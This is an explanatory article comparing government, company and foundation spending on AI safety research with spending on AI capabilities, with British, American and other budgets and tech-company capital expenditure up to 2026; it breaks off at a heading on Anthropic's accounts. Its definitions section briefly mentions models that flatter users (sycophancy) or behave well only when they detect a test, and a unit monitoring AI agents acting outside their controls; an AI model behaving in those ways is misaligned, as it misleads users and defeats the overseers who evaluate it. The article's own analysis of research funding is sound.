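# Public Funding of AI Safety Research Compared with Spending on AI Capabilities

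## What counts as safety spending, capability spending and public money

AI safety research is research meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities, try to make the systems behave as intended, study what happens inside them and build defences against misuse. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies pay for this work. The companies and many governments also pay to make AI more capable, and they spend far more on that. Estimates of the gap depend partly on definitions, because analysts may classify the same work as either safety research or product development.

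Most of the spending relates to general-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that develop the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Their main input is compute, the processing power needed to train, test and run AI. It is usually measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.

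### Safety, alignment and capability

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to define AI safety research, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It limits the field to technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". This includes assessing risks, building systems that are reliable from the start, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for the failures these measures don't prevent, but not research on AI policy. Two clear examples of safety research are filtering weapons-related material out of a model's training data and interpretability, which means working out from a model's internals why it produced a given answer.

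Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with how far an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. It includes work to stop sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users even when their beliefs are harmful. It also includes designing tests to catch models that behave well only because they have detected the test. Safety research also covers safeguards against misuse, because a model that faithfully serves its user is dangerous if that user wants to build a weapon.

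Definitions of alignment differ on whose goals count. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) refers to the goals of a system's operators, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) allows for the intentions and values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The difference affects how spending is counted, because if alignment means doing what the operator wants, a good deal of ordinary product work qualifies.

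Capability work increases what AI systems can do. One example is training a larger model with more compute. Another is teaching a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers, which Bengio and colleagues credit with large gains in mathematics and programming. Capability spending is the money or compute used for this work, excluding the cost of running finished models for customers.

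The boundary of safety research is also unclear. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 research areas in what they call AI reliability and security. Some, such as access control and supply-chain integrity, are security engineering that any large technology company needs. An analyst who counts the whole list will report a much bigger safety budget than one who counts only alignment and tests for dangerous abilities.

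### Two hard cases

Training on human feedback is the most disputed case. People mark the better of two answers from a model. Developers use those marks to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If raters reward honesty and the refusal of dangerous requests, this is alignment. But raters also like correct, useful answers, so the same training makes a better product.

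Ren and colleagues measured how much safety tests and capability tests overlap. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then checked how closely the ranking by that score matched the ranking on tests of alignment with human preferences. The correlation was 78.7% on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, and 62.1% on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models. For comparison, capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" scores simply by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

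This finding is more about tests than about research, though. A correlation across models cannot show whether a particular method made a particular model less likely to deceive, and the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the failures safety researchers fear most may not show up in such tests.

In the comments on the online post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the post's author and a critic debated how much AI investment had resulted from work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The critic guessed that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion into AI capabilities, and gave RLHF most of the credit. The author, who had worked on RLHF, replied that training on good sample dialogues would have done about as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. They moved closer once they saw that they had been counting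 different things. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and the author more or less accepted that. They still disagreed about how much sooner advanced AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. The author estimated one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen. These figures are all guesses, but if the critic is even roughly right, a dollar of safety research can lead to many dollars of capability spending, and no budget will show the connection.

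Spending can be sorted by purpose or by effect. Sorting by purpose counts money as safety spending if the people spending it mean to prevent serious harm. This is easy to do but also easy to abuse, since they declare the purpose themselves. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) sorts by effect, based on whether a project improves the ratio of a system's safety to its capabilities rather than raising both together. That test is better in principle, but it requires measurements that budgets do not contain, so in practice most spending has to be sorted by purpose. For human feedback, a reasonable split is to count the routine training of a commercial model as capability spending, and research on where feedback fails, for instance when raters cannot tell that an answer is wrong, as safety spending.

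Testing for hacking ability is hard to classify for a different reason. Testers give a model a deliberately vulnerable computer system and see whether it can break in, often by asking it to retrieve hidden text. A developer who knows the result can add safeguards or hold back a release. Governments can learn from these tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state testing body, found that recent models that anyone can download performed about as well at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey of 53 experts, such tests ranked fifth for promise, a score that combines importance with the chance of progress, but only four of the experts rated them.

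A good test of a model's hacking ability is also a good exercise for teaching it to hack. Testers have to get the best possible performance from a model, and a developer can train on the same material. Casper and colleagues' safety priorities include AI tools that help defenders find and patch flaws, which means making AI better at finding flaws. Bengio and colleagues warn that the same capabilities may speed up attacks. The testing itself also carries risk, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions security incidents during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A sensible way to classify the spending is by how the result is used. A test that informs a decision about release or safeguards is safety research. If a developer trains a model on the exercises to make it better at hacking, the spending is on capability, even if the team is called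 a safety team.

### Who pays

The figures cover four kinds of funder. National governments spend tax money on their own research bodies and on grants. International bodies such as the United Nations spend contributions from their member governments; *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, cites a preliminary report that the UN's scientific panel on AI issued in July 2026. Foundations use private wealth to make grants to universities and non-profit groups. Companies pay for safety teams from revenue and investors' money. Public money means spending by national governments and international bodies, so foundation grants count as private money even when they serve the public.

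Some spending can be counted twice because it fits under more than one heading. The International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, but staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and of Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat. Part of the cost is therefore presumably in a British budget already, so adding a separate line for "international" spending risks counting it twice. The same problem arises when one foundation gives to another, which then makes its own grants.

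Governments were late to fund AI safety, and the first large sum did not start out as safety money. On 24 April 2023 British ministers announced the first funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which they had unveiled the month before ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose AI model). The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* presented the taskforce mainly as a way to build up British AI, with the funds going into "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". On 18 June the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first, ahead of a global summit that autumn, and AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. This new description moved much of the same money, on paper, from capability spending to safety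 spending.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whatever its official title. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. It examines leading models before and after their release, briefs officials, gives grants, and does its own research on safeguards and alignment. Other governments followed, and according to the AI Security Institute, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US set up a network in November 2024 to develop common ways of evaluating AI. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guide to good practice, which covers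 how outside testers can choose tests and make their results comparable.

These bodies vary in how active they are, and "safety" is disappearing from their names. The network dropped it in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American member is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Searching government budgets for "AI safety" would miss both the British and the American institutes.

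### Money, people and chips

Money is the most common measure of effort, and it is useful because almost everything has a price. But a sum that pays for several university researchers may pay for only one at a frontier lab. Progress also isn't proportional to spending. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated eight research areas as highly important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in any of them.

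Counting researchers avoids the problem of salaries but raises others. Someone has to decide whether an engineer who spends half the week on safety counts as one researcher, half a researcher or none. A headcount also leaves out the equipment people have and the work they automate. Casper and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including for safety testing.

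Unlike the other two units, compute shows who can run large experiments. But it misses work that needs few chips, such as theory or test design, and an hour on a new chip provides more computation than an hour on an old one. A single training run may also serve both safety and capability.

The safety share, meaning safety research as a percentage of a stated total, can vary widely with the unit used to measure it. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers, 100 of them on safety, and lets the safety teams use 2% of its research compute. Its safety share is 10% by headcount and 2% by compute, and both figures are correct.

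### What an announced sum contains

Budget announcements have to be broken down before they can be compared. For example, a hypothetical government might promise £100 million for AI safety over five years. It would spend £40 million on salaries and grants, in equal yearly amounts, and another £40 million in the first year on a computing cluster that will last five years. The remaining £20 million would be the list price of model credits (prepaid use of an AI company's models) that the company has offered to donate.

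| £ million | Announced | Government cash, year 1 | Government cash, each later year | Yearly cost to government, cluster spread over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries and grants | 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Computing cluster | 40 | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Donated credits | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 8 | 16 |

The £100 million is a commitment over several years, so it isn't comparable to another country's spending in a single year. Similarly, two figures that Bengio and colleagues mention in one sentence cover different periods: $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024, and $500 billion pledged over four years for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The Stargate total is almost 15 times the 2024 investment, but it is a pledge rather than actual spending, and it averages $125 billion a year, which is less than four times the 2024 figure.

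The cluster is capital expenditure, meaning spending on a lasting asset rather than on yearly running costs such as salaries. Accountants usually spread such a cost over the asset's life, so the last column shows £8 million, although the government paid £40 million at once. If the government had rented the same chips by the hour, the whole cost would have appeared as a research expense. A company's data centre can both train new models and serve paying customers, so counting its full cost as capability spending overstates what the company spends on research, while leaving it out omits the most expensive thing the research needs.

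Credits are the hardest item to count. The government in the example pays nothing for them. The company gives up only what it costs to supply the service, which may be well below the list price, and the researchers benefit only from the credits they use. In October 2026 the British government promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, with support of "up to £200 million in AI model credits" from OpenAI and Anthropic (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The two sums add up to £300 million, but two-thirds of that is neither public nor cash, and the £200 million is a maximum. The Treasury priced another item in the package, a study of AI's effects on jobs, at £10 million per year, but did not say how many years the lab's £100 million would cover. It is also debatable whether the lab counts as AI safety at all, since its task is to use AI to detect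 biological threats. Casper and colleagues' category of societal resilience would include it, but a definition limited to making AI systems themselves safer would not.

Donated access still has value. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to frontier models to help safety researchers, and some kinds of access are not for sale. The AI Security Institute needs early access to test models before their release, but this access has no list price, so it adds nothing to the institute's budget.

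## What governments spend on AI safety and on AI capabilities

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has its own line in a published budget. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out research spending up to 2030 in October 2025. DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, £240 million in all. According to a footnote, this money is "to maintain current operations". The government's plan until autumn 2026 was therefore to cut the institute's cash funding by 9% and then hold it flat while prices rose. The institute's website gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, but that matches the budget only for 2025–26.

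In its 2025 Spending Review, which fixed departments' budgets for several years, the government put £2 billion into its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a plan for economic growth. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, that sum includes the institute's £240 million. The plan also pays for a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research and for a unit that backs British AI companies. Counting the whole £2 billion as capability spending would therefore misclassify the main British safety budget.

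In October 2026 the Treasury promised the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. It did not say what period the money covers, so the yearly effect depends on how quickly the institute spends it. If the institute spends it evenly over the four years of the existing plan, its budget rises to £90 million a year. If spending starts in April 2027 and lasts three years, the budget for those years is £100 million a year. If the institute spends it all in one year, the budget rises to £180 million and then returns to £60 million. The annual figures later in this section assume four years, which gives the smallest yearly increase.

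The institute's budget also leaves out its priority access to publicly owned computers that cost more than £1.5 billion. Universities and other researchers share these machines, so only part of their cost belongs in the safety total, but leaving that part out understates the institute's resources.

### The October 2026 package

The £120 million was one item in a set of promises that *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put at more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms". Most of that money is for neither safety research nor subsidies to AI companies, as the separate items show.

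| Item | £ million | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing AI systems, research, technical standards |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Detecting AI systems that act outside their intended controls, and responding |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Using AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments |
| Other biosecurity | 65 | Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
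| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Using AI to defend against cyberattacks |
| Public-service cyber security | 24 | Hospitals, schools and local authorities |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | Investing in British AI companies |
| Research and procurement | 60 | AI research and government purchases |
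| Local partnerships | 30 | Regional AI projects |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Economic research, over three years |
| Chip-design academy | 18 | Training |
| AI challenge prize | 15 | Prize money |

The items add up to £685 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) gives a sum of £621 million for those announced before Budget day, and notes that the government had not presented it as an official total. The £621 million excludes the agentic security unit and the public-service money, which were announced later.

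Only the institute and the agentic security unit clearly work on making AI systems themselves safer. Together they receive £160 million, or 23% of the listed total. The amount spent on research may be lower, since the unit will monitor AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and respond to incidents, which is closer to an emergency service than to research. Defences against cyberattacks and biological threats don't address how to stop an AI system from deceiving its users, and a hospital would need most of the same cyber defences even if every attacker were human. Ministers could still argue that these defences belong in an AI safety budget because AI is making both threats worse, and that is a fair case for spending the money.

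OpenAI and Anthropic are offering the AI Biosecurity Lab "up to £200 million" in credits, access and support. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI is offering £100 million in compute and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support, so part of its contribution is staff time. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government wants philanthropists to help pay for it, so some of its future spending will fall outside the public accounts.

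### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute also runs a fund for outside researchers, the Alignment Project, which makes grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026, new partners brought the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding. About one application in thirteen succeeded, and the average grant was roughly £450,000. The low success rate shows that many researchers want to do this work, though it doesn't indicate how many of the rejected projects deserved funding.

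The winners include LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both writing in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Grants also went to economists at Yale and MIT, who are applying incentive theory to the control of AI systems, and to a Stanford team testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The Stanford team is also testing a technical change that might make training faster and improve performance, and if it does, an alignment grant will have paid for an advance in capabilities too.

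The AI Security Institute, a British government body, runs the £27 million fund, but some of the money is private. The institute's *The Alignment Project* lists as funders the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, two other British public research funders, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. It also lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, and several philanthropic and investment funds. Governments gave less than £21.4 million, because OpenAI gave £5.6 million and the other private funders also contributed. Any money the institute contributed probably came from its own budget, so adding the whole fund to that budget would count some money twice.

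It is also uncertain whether the fund will run every year. In February the institute said applications for another round would open in the summer, but it now says on its project page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. It expects to offer other academic grants.

Safeguarded AI, another British safety programme, is larger but gets less attention. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs high-risk research, announced the £59 million project in 2024. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that the Alignment Project's opening budget was small by comparison. ARIA also helps fund the Alignment Project.

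### What Britain spends on developing and using AI

Most British public money for developing AI goes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* sets aside £1,584 million for AI over the four years from April 2026. About £1.1 billion of this is for government and social priorities, and the rest is for innovative companies. UKRI's AI budget grows every year, while DSIT planned to keep the safety institute's budget flat.

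| £ million | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI's targeted AI funding | 244 | 363 | 455 | 524 |
| AI Security Institute, October 2025 plan | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Institute with the extra £120 million, spread evenly (estimate) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| UKRI pounds per institute pound, October 2025 plan | 4.1 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| UKRI pounds per institute pound, with the extra money | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 |

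Even with the extra £120 million, the gap between the two budgets roughly doubles by the end of the decade. The October announcement made the gap smaller throughout that period than it would otherwise have been.

Some of UKRI's money will go to safety research. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, which introduced UKRI's first AI strategy in February 2026, lists "championing responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of six priorities. The other five are new technology, the use of AI in research, skills, economic growth, and data and infrastructure. The named projects also mostly serve purposes other than safety. They include up to £137 million for scientific discovery with AI, starting with new drugs, and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge. The government gave no amount for the responsible AI priority, so nobody outside UKRI can tell what share of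 its AI budget will go to safety. If the share were a tenth, that would be about £24 million in 2026–27, or 40% of the institute's planned budget for the year.

UKRI has a separate £750 million over the same four years for a national supercomputing service at Edinburgh, of which £240 million falls in 2026–27. Climate scientists and physicists will use the service as well as AI researchers, so counting the full amount would overstate AI spending.

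Estimates of the wider compute programme are harder to reconcile. In January 2026 the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* described a £2 billion commitment to expand the country's computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, while UKRI mentions a £1 billion commitment by DSIT to the same expansion. Civil Service World reported £2 billion for the entire action plan. These sums almost certainly overlap, so adding them to reach £5 billion would almost certainly overstate the funding.

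The government has also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to back British AI companies, and the October package included another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. Much of this money is investment, which the Treasury may recover if the companies do well, unlike a research grant.

### The United States

American safety spending is smaller and takes longer to trace. Each year Congress passes spending acts that cover groups of agencies, and attaches to each an explanatory statement with instructions about smaller sums. One of these acts funds the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurement methods. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as it is still called in budget papers, is part of NIST and is the American counterpart of the British institute. The House Science Committee (2026) identifies the act for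 fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) as Division A of Public Law 119-74.

Federal Budget IQ, which tracks American budgets, quotes the explanatory statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's work on AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding that work through the centre. The first figure is a minimum and the second a maximum, though people often repeat both as fixed amounts. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, the statement "indicates congressional intent".

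NIST's own figure for the centre is slightly different. In a June 2026 budget briefing, NIST (2026) gave a baseline of $11.0 million and a request for $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The request is the president's proposal, and Congress decides what the centre gets.

Not all of the centre's money is safety spending. In March, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre: supporting the adoption of AI across the American economy, shaping conditions abroad to favour American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment fits the definition of safety research, and so does some of the work on adversaries, such as preventing the theft of dangerous models, but promoting adoption doesn't. NIST justified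 the proposed increase largely as a way to speed up innovation and spread American AI around the world.

NIST also works on safety outside the centre, in its Information Technology Laboratory, which does AI research, testing and evaluation and writes guidelines and standards. NIST's spending on AI safety therefore lies somewhere between a fraction of $10 million and a little over $55 million. The British institute's planned £60 million is worth about $81 million at the exchange rate of October 2026, when Hürriyet Daily News valued £120 million at $161 million. That is more than seven times what the American centre has, although Britain's economy is much smaller.

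Two bigger sources of American research money are harder to divide between safety and capabilities. One is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities and has $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee says $7.18 billion of this is for research, "including investments in artificial intelligence and quantum information science", but its summary gives no separate amount for AI. The NSF funds both safety and capability research, and a single grant can involve both.

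The US Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2025, mostly to develop and use it. Its research agency, DARPA, has also paid for work on making AI systems harder to deceive, through its GARD programme. Under the purpose test from the previous section, such research counts as safety if it aims to stop a system from failing dangerously. In a weapon, the same research also makes the system more effective, so the test gives no clear answer.

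The largest recent American pledge is for using AI in scientific research. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on this. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money would pay for research awards, datasets and facilities. The pledge adds detail to the Genesis Mission, a White House programme for American leadership in AI that had no defined budget when it began in November 2025.

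The $5 billion pledge is 500 times the centre's $10 million, but the comparison is unfair because the pledge has no stated period, while the $10 million is for one year. If agencies spread the pledge over five years, the yearly amount would be 100 times the centre's funding, or 18 times the funding for all of NIST's AI work. The comparison is also unfair because at least part of the pledge is not new money. The NSF, NASA and other agencies will supply it from their own budgets at a time when the administration expects federal science funding to fall.

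Another problem with calling the pledge capability spending is that most of it looks closer to adoption. A chemist who uses an existing model to search for a new battery material isn't making the model more capable. Some of the money will probably improve AI systems, because specialised scientific datasets are useful for training them. But the pledge is better evidence of the administration's priorities than of how much it spends to advance AI itself.

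### Other governments

For most other countries, the available official figures are older and cover AI programmes as a whole more than safety. Canada is an exception. Its April 2024 federal budget gave the new Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years and put C$2 billion, 40 times as much, into computing power for AI over the same period. The institute helps fund the Alignment Project, so some of its money supports research chosen in London.

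The gap is wider in India. In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the country's first national AI programme, worth about 104 billion rupees over five years. The largest part is for computing. The part called Safe and Trusted AI received about 205 million rupees, or 0.2% of the total, though Indian researchers may well do safety work under other headings.

In February 2025, the European Union announced InvestAI, an initiative that aims to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for a fund to build very large computing centres. Most of the €200 billion is supposed to come from private investors, so the total isn't comparable to a government safety budget. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for technical help in assessing the risks of such models.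 That figure excludes the office's staff costs and any safety research that the EU's general science programmes fund.

Singapore's AI safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre that opened in 2022 with S$50 million and took on the safety role in 2024. The centre also works on privacy and other kinds of digital trust, so S$50 million is an upper limit on how much of that grant went to AI safety. Singapore's 2024 budget promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, skills and industry.

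Japan and South Korea run their institutes inside larger public technology bodies, so the cost of their safety work is hard to separate. Both governments also have large programmes for AI capabilities. In late 2024, Japan announced a plan for at least 10 trillion yen of public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. That total includes loans and guarantees as well as grants, and much of it goes to chip factories. South Korea's government proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI in its 2026 budget, about three times the previous year's amount.

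China's spending is the hardest to estimate because central ministries, local governments and state-backed investment funds all pay for AI. One such fund, set up in January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan to invest. China's nearest equivalent to a safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a group of existing universities and research bodies. Spending on its members' safety research would therefore be spread across many budgets, and most of it would not appear in the association's own budget.

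### The figures on an annual basis

The table below converts the clearest figures to yearly amounts. Sums with no stated period are spread over an assumed four years for Britain and five for the United States. The Canadian and Indian figures are yearly averages of five-year commitments, and their dollar values are approximate.

| Item | Type | Own currency per year | $ million per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
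| UK: AI Security Institute | Safety | £60m | 81 | Plan for 2026–27 |
| UK: extra money for the institute | Safety | £30m | 40 | Estimate, from £120m |
| UK: National Agentic Security Unit | Safety | £10m | 13 | Estimate, from £40m |
| UK: ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Safety | £15m | 20 | Estimate, from £59m |
| UK: UKRI's targeted AI funding | Development and use | £244m | 327 | Plan for 2026–27 |
| UK: Edinburgh supercomputing service | Development and use | £240m | 322 | Plan for 2026–27; serves all sciences |
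| UK: Sovereign AI Unit and Fund | Development and use | £140m | 188 | Estimate, from up to £560m |
| US: NIST's AI centre | Partly safety | $10m | 10 | Maximum for fiscal 2026 |
| US: all NIST AI work, including the centre | Partly safety | $55m | 55 | Minimum for fiscal 2026 |
| US: AI in science | Mostly use | $1,000m | 1,000 | Estimate, from $5bn |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Safety | C$10m | 7 | Estimate, from C$50m |
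| Canada: AI computing | Development and use | C$400m | 290 | Estimate, from C$2bn |
| India: Safe and Trusted AI | Safety | 41m rupees | Under 1 | Estimate, from 205m rupees |
| India: rest of the IndiaAI Mission | Development and use | 20.7bn rupees | 220 | Estimate, from 104bn rupees |

On these figures, Britain spends between three and eight pounds on developing and using AI for every pound on safety. The low estimate includes all the estimated safety items and excludes the Edinburgh supercomputer. The high estimate uses only the published plans for 2026–27, including the supercomputer but not the October money. The gap is wider in the other three countries, but their data are too incomplete to rank them. The American figures, for instance, omit defence and almost all NSF spending. The table supports only the weaker claim that each of these governments spends several times more on AI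 development and use than on work it identifies as safety. These figures exclude spending by companies, which is far larger.

The biggest omission is probably safety work funded through general research grants. UKRI will give English universities about £2.3 billion in block funding in 2026–27, which they can spend as they choose. If a university uses part of it to pay a professor who studies alignment, that spending appears in no AI budget. Capability research funded this way is also uncounted, and since far more academics work on making AI useful than on making it safe, counting both might well widen the gap.

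The figures also leave out classified work. Intelligence agencies have reasons to study how AI systems fail and how enemies might misuse them, but they don't publish what they spend on it. AI safety research and intelligence work are closely linked in Britain, where the AI Security Institute's interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Secret budgets also pay for AI that helps to gather intelligence or fight wars, so there is no way to tell whether including them would raise or lower the ratio.

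Most of the entries are planned spending, and agencies don't always spend what they are allocated. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide, since it can move money between years or withdraw it from programmes that perform poorly. At the July hearing, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the US government had held up, and he said he didn't know the details.

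## What companies and foundations spend on each

AI companies spend far more than the governments in the table above. Their largest outlay is capital expenditure, mainly on data centres and their chips. The forecasts that five American companies gave with their latest results total as much as $828 billion for 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the forecasts for the four biggest spenders changed during the year.

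| $ billion for 2026 | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | At least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| SpaceX (owner of the AI developer xAI) | – | Up to 88 |

In *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, Chang (2026) puts the total for the first four at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. They had spent over $515 billion of that by the end of September, and the rest is a forecast. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Cash may become a constraint, because in the third quarter of 2026 every company in the table except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than its operations brought in.

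### What the data centres are for

Most of this capacity doesn't serve AI research. Amazon expects the majority of its $220 billion to go to its cloud division, AWS, which rents computers to other firms. In the third quarter, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion. Some AWS customers, including Anthropic, are frontier labs that use part of the capacity to train new models, but AWS also runs a lot of ordinary business software.

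Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2026, or slightly more, will go to Google Cloud. The rest is for Google DeepMind and other Google products. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that DeepMind accounts for slightly under half of Google's total, including the compute that runs its Gemini models for cloud customers. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought that Meta used about half of its AI compute to recommend posts and advertisements, although it has probably shifted towards frontier models since then.

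Frontier labs also divide their compute between developing models and running them for customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving development a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI has also broken down the costs of three other developers, using press reports for Anthropic and share-sale documents for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

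| Company and period | Research and training compute, $ million | Compute for serving customers, $ million | Research and training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% |

A developer with few customers uses nearly all its chips for research, but that share tends to fall as sales grow. A developer's compute bill can therefore rise much faster than its spending on capabilities.

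Epoch AI thinks the five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If each lab used 50% to 60% of its compute for research and training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, then a rough estimate is that their research and training took less than 30% of the world total.

The equipment lasts for years, so 30% of $828 billion still can't be counted as a single year's capability spending. According to Alphabet's breakdown for the third quarter, quoted by Fitzgerald, about 65% of its technical investment went on servers and networking equipment, which last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. Spread over those lifetimes, $200 billion of purchases costs Alphabet $23 billion to $32 billion a year. If a quarter of the new capacity went to research at DeepMind,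 that research would account for $6 billion to $8 billion a year, on top of the cost of equipment bought in earlier years.

This estimate may understate what the companies spend on capabilities. Chips used to serve customers this month can train a new model next month, and companies are building on this scale in large part because they hope to develop better models. Capital expenditure is therefore a reasonable guide to how much training the industry could do, though not to how much it does now.

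Adding AI developers' computing bills to the capital expenditure totals also risks double counting. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so their bills help pay for data centres already included in those totals. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres in Memphis and part of another. Adding that rent to SpaceX's capital expenditure would count many of the same chips twice.

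The labs' compute bills are the better starting point for estimating capability spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If half of that still goes to research and training, that is $25 billion at one lab, excluding salaries.

### Anthropic's accounts

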